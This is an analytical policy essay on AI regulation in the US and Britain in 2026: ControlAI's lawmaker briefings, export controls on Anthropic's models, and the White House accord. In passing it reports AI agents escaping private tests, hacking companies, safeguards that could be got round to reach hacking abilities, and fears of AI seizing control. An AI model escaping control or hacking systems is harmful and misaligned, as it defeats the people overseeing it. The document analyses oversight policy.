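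Committees can still advertise impressive records by backing safe candidates. White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but had spread small sums among candidates almost certain to win. Its side won 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

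Election results can't show how many candidates kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target. An observer in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) expected the winning side to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Such a threat could have influenced Congress throughout 2026 without changing the result of any race, though it will be less convincing after November.

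### The argument from competition with China

American officials usually describe the rivalry as a race with China. They argue that the most advanced AI will give whoever has it a decisive military and economic lead, and that China won't stop if the United States does. They conclude that American limits would give the lead to an authoritarian state without making anyone safer. The United States would be in the same position as company A when it holds back alone. This is probably the strongest reason an informed official has for opposing limits on development, but it is a poor reason to oppose disclosure or testing, which hardly slow companies down.

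The argument depends on what China would do, and the signs are mixed. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. Since September 2025, it has also required labels on AI-generated content. These rules largely aim to control information, and they don't limit how capable a model may become. But they show that the Chinese government is willing to make its AI companies wait for permission.

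Chinese officials have also spoken about loss of control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In September 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published guidelines that mention the possibility of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to seize control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. Yet the guidelines are not binding, and since 2017 the government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. An American official could not tell from these statements alone whether China would keep to a limit it could secretly break, though inspections might settle the question.

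In at least one case, a company's commercial interest seems to have counted for more with the United States government than the fear of falling behind in the AI race. Nvidia won approval from the Trump administration to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the defence bill for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but a government that really expected the winner of the race to dominate the world would be more likely to keep the chips.

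### Are the warnings self-serving?

Other critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger for their own gain. Warning that a product might end the world could impress investors by making it seem powerful. Expensive safety rules could also keep smaller competitors out. Brad Knott, a Republican congressman, told reporters he distrusted large businesses that wanted to "leverage big government to suppress competition". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they originated them.

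Wimbish and Dayen suspect a financial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending investors' money so fast that a slowdown might suit them, and safety is a more respectable reason to give than a shortage of cash. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety". The same month, Dario Amodei said that the government and the public needed to have a stake in AI, which Wimbish and Dayen interpret as a request for taxpayers' money.

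Self-interest gives governments a reason to check the companies' evidence and to be careful about letting them draft the rules. It doesn't show that the danger is small, because a warning can be both self-interested and true.

The claim about competitors fits the record badly. Astral Codex Ten replied to this accusation by pointing out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill of 2024. Anthropic supported it only after the drafters took its comments into account. The state laws that passed exempt start-ups from most of their requirements, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the mild one in Illinois. This suggests that companies support rules that cost them little and resist expensive ones, which is a good reason to worry that the rules will be weak, but not that the dangers are invented.

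The warnings have had mixed results at best as publicity. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI systems that might "maybe kill us all". Many people who give the warnings also have no AI model to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor.

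Financial motives for wanting a slowdown are harder to rule out. Executives who feared a catastrophe would want an agreement that bound their rivals, but so would executives who wanted to save money without losing their place in the market. The terms they accept would be better evidence of their motives than their speeches. Companies worried about safety should be willing to let inspectors in and to keep competing on the price of models they already sell, both of which a cartel would want to avoid.

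### Telling ignorance from interest

If ignorance is the main obstacle, legislators who know more about the risk should support limits more often than similar colleagues who know less. If self-interest is the main obstacle, knowledge should make little difference, and votes should follow donations, local investment or the fear of losing a seat. The most useful evidence would be recorded votes on a costly limit by legislators who had already said they feared human extinction from AI. Such votes are scarce because the measures that have reached a final vote are mostly light.

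Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he said he shared the concern about catastrophe. His veto is the closest example of interests, rather than ignorance, blocking regulation, but he may have thought the bill was badly designed.

Remarks by Republicans in Congress in September 2026 fit several explanations. When a reporter asked Ralph Norman whether Congress should act by the end of the year, he said, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it." His answer closely matches ControlAI's view. Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, already feared "a Chernobyl moment" and wanted to act soon, although he also agreed with what he took to be Trump's objection to excessive regulation. Downing had heard the warnings and thought their urgency false. He may just disagree with them, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, without being ignorant or bought.

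Economic interest can also cause ignorance. A legislator whose district depends on a new data centre has little reason to attend a briefing on why it might be dangerous, and can use the subject's complexity as an excuse to avoid an awkward vote. In a survey, that legislator would appear simply to be uninformed.

If fear of losing their seats kept British politicians quiet about AI risk, members of the House of Lords, who never have to win an election, should join ControlAI's campaign more readily than MPs. But according to lgonza, the campaign's supporters at Westminster are split almost equally between the two houses, even though the Lords has more members. This counts only slightly against the idea that electoral pressure silences MPs, because they risk little by signing a statement.

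The Congress that meets in January 2027 will offer a better test. Democrats have won control of it, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), and its members have seen that AI money does not reliably win elections. If they pass limits that the previous Congress would not, weaker pressure from the industry may be part of the reason. But they also heard a great deal about extinction in the months before the election, which will make the two causes hard to separate.

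A bill could also fail because of a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law, which has little to do with either. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, by POGO's count, and CNBC found that both super PAC networks support some guardrails. The networks disagree most about preemption. Even if every member of Congress feared extinction, they might still spend a year arguing over whether California could keep its own law.

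## Does briefing lawmakers change what they do? The British evidence

ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians about extinction risk since late 2024, asked each of them for a public commitment, and published the results. These results are the best evidence from any campaign on whether briefings change what lawmakers do. Many of the parliamentarians it briefed have since spoken publicly about superintelligence, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

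### How a briefing works

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI was slow, so the team began emailing the others too, and kept emailing those who did not reply. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend.

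García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI became too dangerous, its board would stop it.

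The briefers begin with the Center for AI Safety's statement and its signatories, because a warning about extinction is easier to believe from Geoffrey Hinton or Sam Altman than from an unknown campaigner. They explain that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and so cannot fully explain what the systems do. They point out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must first prove their products safe. They may also show a YouGov poll, which ControlAI helped run, in which 87% of the British public wanted the same rule for AI. Finally, they ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's own statement.

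That statement calls superintelligence a security threat and reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It also praises specialised AI and presents binding rules as a promise that Britain has already made. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing).

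Signing is therefore easy for MPs. A Labour MP who signs is endorsing the party's own manifesto, and an opposition MP is reminding the government of a promise it hasn't kept. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks lawmakers who want to join only for "a quick email". The sentence on extinction just reports what other people have said, so an MP could agree with it and still think extinction very unlikely. A signature is good evidence that an MP knows about the warnings, but much weaker evidence that they believe them.

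Signing the statement carries some risk to a politician's reputation. According to García Martínez, when ControlAI first showed it to several MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would put their name to a text with the word "extinction" in it.

### How many signed

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. A year later the proportion was about one in two. lgonza and a co-author report that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on British lawmakers.

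Among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed, 48.5% went on to sign. Dividing all 125 signatures by the 160 meetings gives a higher figure, 78%, because some people signed without a meeting or before it began. If all 160 meetings were with lawmakers who were not yet supporters, they produced about 78 signatures, and roughly 45 came some other way. Few of those came from public pressure. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent British politicians over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. More probably came through colleagues. García Martínez says that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing others.

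If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed, and just under half of all 160, then the success rate rose to about 60% among the later ones. We would expect this rise if ControlAI's argument about common knowledge is right. But the briefers also had more practice by then, and AI was improving. García Martínez credits part of the change to the pace of AI development and to the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

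Growth then seems to have slowed. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125" on 30 July 2026. That figure may have been out of date, and the campaign could have lost some names in the Scottish and Welsh elections in early May.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking for a ban, which is the best sign that signing the earlier statement was more than a courtesy. Stan reported that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If most of them had signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to make a much stronger demand. However, the letter came less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and two Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction that same week. Some of the 70 might have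 signed the letter without ever being briefed.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed.

| Campaign and launch year | Supporters counted | Time taken | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Private briefings |
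| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum (2011) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | A network of MPs |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | Open letters |
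| Results UK, an anti-poverty charity (1986) | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | Meetings and events |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Letters from the public |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Online form |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Door-knocking |

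Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, since it is also a small group that asks parliamentarians to take a public position. Zero Hour gained about 45 supporters a year, and ControlAI about 94. García Martínez dates ControlAI's first briefings to September 2024, a few months earlier than the comparison does. Using that date would lower ControlAI's rate to 75 a year, which is still fast for a subject that most politicians had never discussed, whereas Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began.

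The conflict of interest matters more here than in the paper's count of ministers' meetings, because these figures come partly from ControlAI, which could also comment on the draft. Some of the paper's judgements are generous. It rates signing ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment, the same as backing Zero Hour's bill, although the statement doesn't name a bill. It also says ControlAI has reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but Westminster and the devolved legislatures together have around 1,700 members, so 125 is nearer 7%.

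Fast recruitment is also weak evidence that a law will follow. According to the comparison, only two of the other campaigns led to a major change in the law or constitution, and both had strong public support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act 2008. Before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public wanted a referendum on the EU, and 81 Conservative MPs later defied their party to vote for one. ControlAI has persuaded lawmakers one at a time in private meetings, which might not put the same pressure on a government. But the Big Ask took three and a half years to get its law, and ControlAI's campaign is only about two years old.

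### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI says it contacted every British lawmaker. If so, only about one in ten accepted a meeting, and those who did may already have been more worried about AI than the rest. Some of the best-known signatories didn't need ControlAI to tell them about the subject. Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, had worked for years on nuclear dangers. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, Browne (2026) goes further than the statement he signed, arguing that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition.

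The campaign had no control group, and nobody measured what lawmakers believed before and after their briefings. It is therefore easier to see that lawmakers changed what they did than to tell whether the briefings caused it.

ControlAI could test fairly cheaply whether briefings change what legislators do, in a country where it is just starting. It could offer briefings to a randomly chosen half of the legislators and send the other half only the statement and a request to sign. After six months it could compare the signatures, speeches and parliamentary questions of everyone in each half, including those who refused a meeting, so that the keenest people would not distort the result. Some legislators in the second half would hear about the briefings from colleagues, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A large difference would still be much better evidence than the present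 success rate.

ControlAI probably caused some of the change. Its staff describe lawmakers who had never heard of the risk but signed after a meeting. It would be strange if so many of them had been about to take up the subject at the same time, especially in 2025, before the incidents that put AI on the front pages. But the 48.5% is the proportion who signed among lawmakers willing to listen, not the chance that a briefing will change a typical MP's mind.

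### From a signature to an amendment

One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI has since given its supporters more to do. MPs began calling for a prohibition in December 2025, and the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one about an international moratorium.

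In the debate of 8 January, one peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said a book had begun their lifelong interest in the subject, and recalled first speaking about it in the House in their 20s. The campaign may have created an occasion to express that concern, but a briefing can't have caused it. These debates did not end in a binding decision, though ministers had to answer questions about superintelligence.

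The campaign came closest to changing the law with new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and proposed it in March 2026. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent added their names. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, sets out how it would have worked:

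1. Ministers could make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one.
2. They could give the order only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this risked a catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.
3. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, and rehearse for it.
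4. Ministers would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days, and operators could challenge some of the enforcement measures in the High Court.
5. Every six months, ministers would report on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

NC12 was a modest measure. It would not have limited what a company could build, and its text never mentions extinction. It would have applied only if the AI system that caused the emergency was available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It probably would not have covered a model that escaped from a company's private tests, as OpenAI's agents did a few months later.

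The government still did not accept it. On 16 June the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that he recognised Sobel's concerns but the bill already covered them. He said that if a compromised network threatened national security, the government could give orders to the organisation running it, and could "require an entity to cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026). He did not say that data centres would have to install shutdown equipment or rehearse using it. But his statement is a small gain for the campaign, because it puts on record that the government thinks it will have this power.

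MPs never voted on NC12. They rejected three other amendments that day, each by at least 84 votes, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows. A milder proposal did not reach a vote either. It would have required the authorities to send the AI Security Institute details of AI-related cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords, where peers were still proposing amendments in August.

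NC12 would almost certainly have lost, given the government's majority. But a vote would have shown how many of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement were willing to oppose the government on the issue. There was no vote, so there is no record of any of them doing something that might damage their career.

### The superintelligence bill and the call for a general AI law

On 8 September Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines superintelligent systems by their ability to get round or disable the human authorities responsible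 for national security.

The government refused to support the bill, and a backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without that support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did say it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, and it has not become law.

In mid-September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight because it considered existing legislation unable to manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The report appeared during a wave of alarm about extinction, but the committee had probably started work well before then, since parliamentary inquiries usually take months. Its main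 concern was human rights. As in the American states, people who want AI laws for other reasons may be useful allies, though a law written for those reasons might do little about superintelligence.

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

British ministers have known about extinction risk for years. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His answer was to found the AI Safety Institute, which tests models before and after release. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

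Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules, and repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that month. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". No frontier AI bill followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some AI safety rules, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but according to Rough they had not used these powers by mid-October. After the Hugging Face attack the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but again placed no new duties on the companies that develop the agents.

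Ignorance of the warnings therefore can't explain the delay. Ministers may have repeated the warnings without being convinced by them, which would fit the stronger form of the precondition view. They also had other reasons to wait. They have maintained that existing rules are sufficient, and the institute lets them examine models without a new law. They also heard far more from the industry than from campaigners. ControlAI had about one documented meeting with ministers in a period when companies had at least 530.

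Britain also depends on technology from abroad. A British law could bind Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, but not its competitors in California or China. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". Asked what success would look like, Berger said she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but also to invest heavily in British AI. It is not surprising that ministers hesitate to impose limits that might discourage investment when a leading supporter of the campaign wants more of it.

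Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, gave the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he proposed the Manchester Compact to the G20 in November and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Putting international principles first fits Yudkowsky's argument that a partial ban would be of little use. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president calls the danger a hoax, so Britain could wait a long time for strong principles. Britain didn't wait for the rest of the world on climate change, and passed the Climate Change Act seven years before the Paris Agreement.

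ControlAI may have had some influence on the proposal. In their letter of 11 September, the parliamentarians asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty, and he did choose to seek an agreement through the G20. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office before he took over. But the AI Security Institute briefed Burnham himself, and any G20 host has to find topics for discussion. He also left out the parliamentarians' main request, a ban on superintelligence.

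### What the briefings have changed

Briefings seem to get lawmakers to discuss superintelligence. In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence followed. Two people from ControlAI testified, as did several from like-minded organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. A small group is unlikely to have received so many invitations by chance, although hearings don't commit a parliament to do anything.

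Briefings can also correct basic gaps in knowledge. García Martínez quotes another advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver, on meetings with congressional offices in Washington. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, one member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its inner workings, and a district office director asked for help explaining what a data centre was. These are one advocate's recollections, and they do not show what the offices did afterwards. But an office that learns of a gap in whistleblower law has a specific problem it can fix without taking a view on extinction.

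There is no good evidence yet that briefings change votes or laws. This may be partly because ControlAI has mostly briefed people who cannot make laws by themselves. In Britain, the government decides which bills get enough time to pass, and a government with a large majority can ignore 93 backbenchers and peers, many of whom are in opposition or unelected. ControlAI has allowed for this, and expects support in Parliament to put pressure on ministers eventually. So far, ministers have repeated the warning in public but declined to legislate. More briefings for backbenchers will help only if they make it harder for ministers to keep declining.

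## Does sudden alarm lead to binding rules? The United States in 2026

AI alarmed American officials twice in 2026. In the spring they learned that a new model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and in September researchers at a leading company warned that AI could kill everyone. News of each danger reached the whole American government within days, whereas ControlAI briefed British lawmakers one at a time over two years. The hacking danger led to a binding restriction within about two months, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response to the extinction warning. If officials had failed to regulate mainly because they didn't know about extinction risk, the September warning should have produced the stronger rules.

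### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

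Officials understood this danger easily. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes systems that find unknown flaws, write working attack code and carry out complex operations with little human help. A reader can see why that matters to a hospital or an army without having a view on superintelligence.

The White House drafted an executive order on AI partly because of Mythos, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes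 the delay to worries about American competitiveness. It says the version he signed on 2 June cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30. Testing is voluntary under the final order but would have been mandatory under the earlier draft, according to The Next Web.

Mythos was no less dangerous on 2 June than on 21 May, and officials presumably understood it equally well on both dates. The weakening of the order therefore supports the view that rivalry limits regulation more than ignorance does. But without Mythos there might have been no order at all, since the administration had previously been proud of leaving AI companies alone.

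The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three stages:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
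3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. It also tells agencies to improve their defences and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws. It does not mention extinction or loss of control.

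### The export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to make it suitable for public use, but three days later nobody could use it.

Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

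The government acted on a disputed report. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials acted without publishing their evidence or waiting for criminals or spies to exploit the weaknesses. Sceptics say governments should not take this kind of precaution against extinction.

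Lutnick relied on two existing powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it send a company a private letter saying that a product needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department often sends these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

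Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the letter to Anthropic stretched these powers. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration did not enforce, had covered a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) but not the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have it. And a concern about spies from particular countries is a weak basis for a rule that also covers people from other countries, such as Canada. One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers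 about the government's willingness to intervene.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days.

This episode fits poorly with the strict version of the precondition view. An administration whose president would later call extinction risk a hoax forced a leading company, Anthropic, to withdraw its newest models. None of the American state laws allows an official to do that. But the order did not stop Anthropic from training more powerful models, and safety may not have been the only motive. Just Security notes that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and that some people suspected the government of singling the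 company out.

The episode probably also made the voluntary review harder to refuse. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models only to a small group of partners, which it called a "short-term step". On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft reviewed a draft of the permanent framework at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would not publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. By December, the newsletter Transformer described the administration's approach as a licensing system in all but name. If so, the June alarm led to some real restraint, but no outsider can check how much, and a future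 administration could drop it without asking Congress.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic, giving up his shares in the company. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, Reuters reported. Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years.

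None of this was new to anyone who had read the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. But Coxon had lost money by speaking out, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. AI agents had also been in the news all summer for hacking real companies, so members of Congress had recent examples of AI doing things its makers did not intend.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. In Britain, ControlAI took about eight months of briefings to get its first two dozen signatures. A frightening public event can evidently spread awareness much faster than private meetings, at least among politicians with an election two months away.

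Their proposals had little in common. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Moran called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said AI had to flourish. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a ban on superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Solender judged that Congress had only reached the "concepts of a plan" stage.

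Some members were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same member thought Congress needed to understand AI better, but did not want to spend staff time on it and hoped a special committee would do the work. Another briefing might not have helped, because this member had already heard the warning, rejected it, and had no plans to look into it further. Trump also said on 10 September that he was not concerned, and four days later he called the danger a hoax.

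The opinions of Trump and the party leaders who decide what Congress votes on mattered more than most. The House was about to recess for the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but nothing broader on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the election as "essentially shut".

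Congress had AI bills to vote on. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that members had introduced dozens. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The alarm gave many ordinary members a reason to act, but it either did not reach or did not persuade the few who control the agenda. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as a job for 2027.

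### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and Johnson met the heads of the big technology companies at the White House. Trump signed two documents that day. The first was an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The government also launched a chatbot that day to help people find public services. Under the order, officials would describe this chatbot with almost the same word that researchers use for a machine that could end humanity, which may make the difference harder to explain to members of Congress.

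The second document was a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The president signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

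1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
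4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers more than the June order, which dealt only with hacking. A company that monitored its models' behaviour during training might notice if one began to pursue its own goals. In that respect, an official document did address the dangers Coxon warned about.

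But the accord does not bind anyone. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

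Trump had not changed his mind about extinction. On the same day he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the United States was leading China "by a lot". But he had political reasons to be seen doing something. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken on 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Data centres were also unpopular, and the election was five weeks away. Public pressure can apparently get a response from a president who does not believe in the danger, as long as he has to give up very little.

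The accord has since become somewhat firmer. In October the White House's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In early December the task force agreed on dates with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

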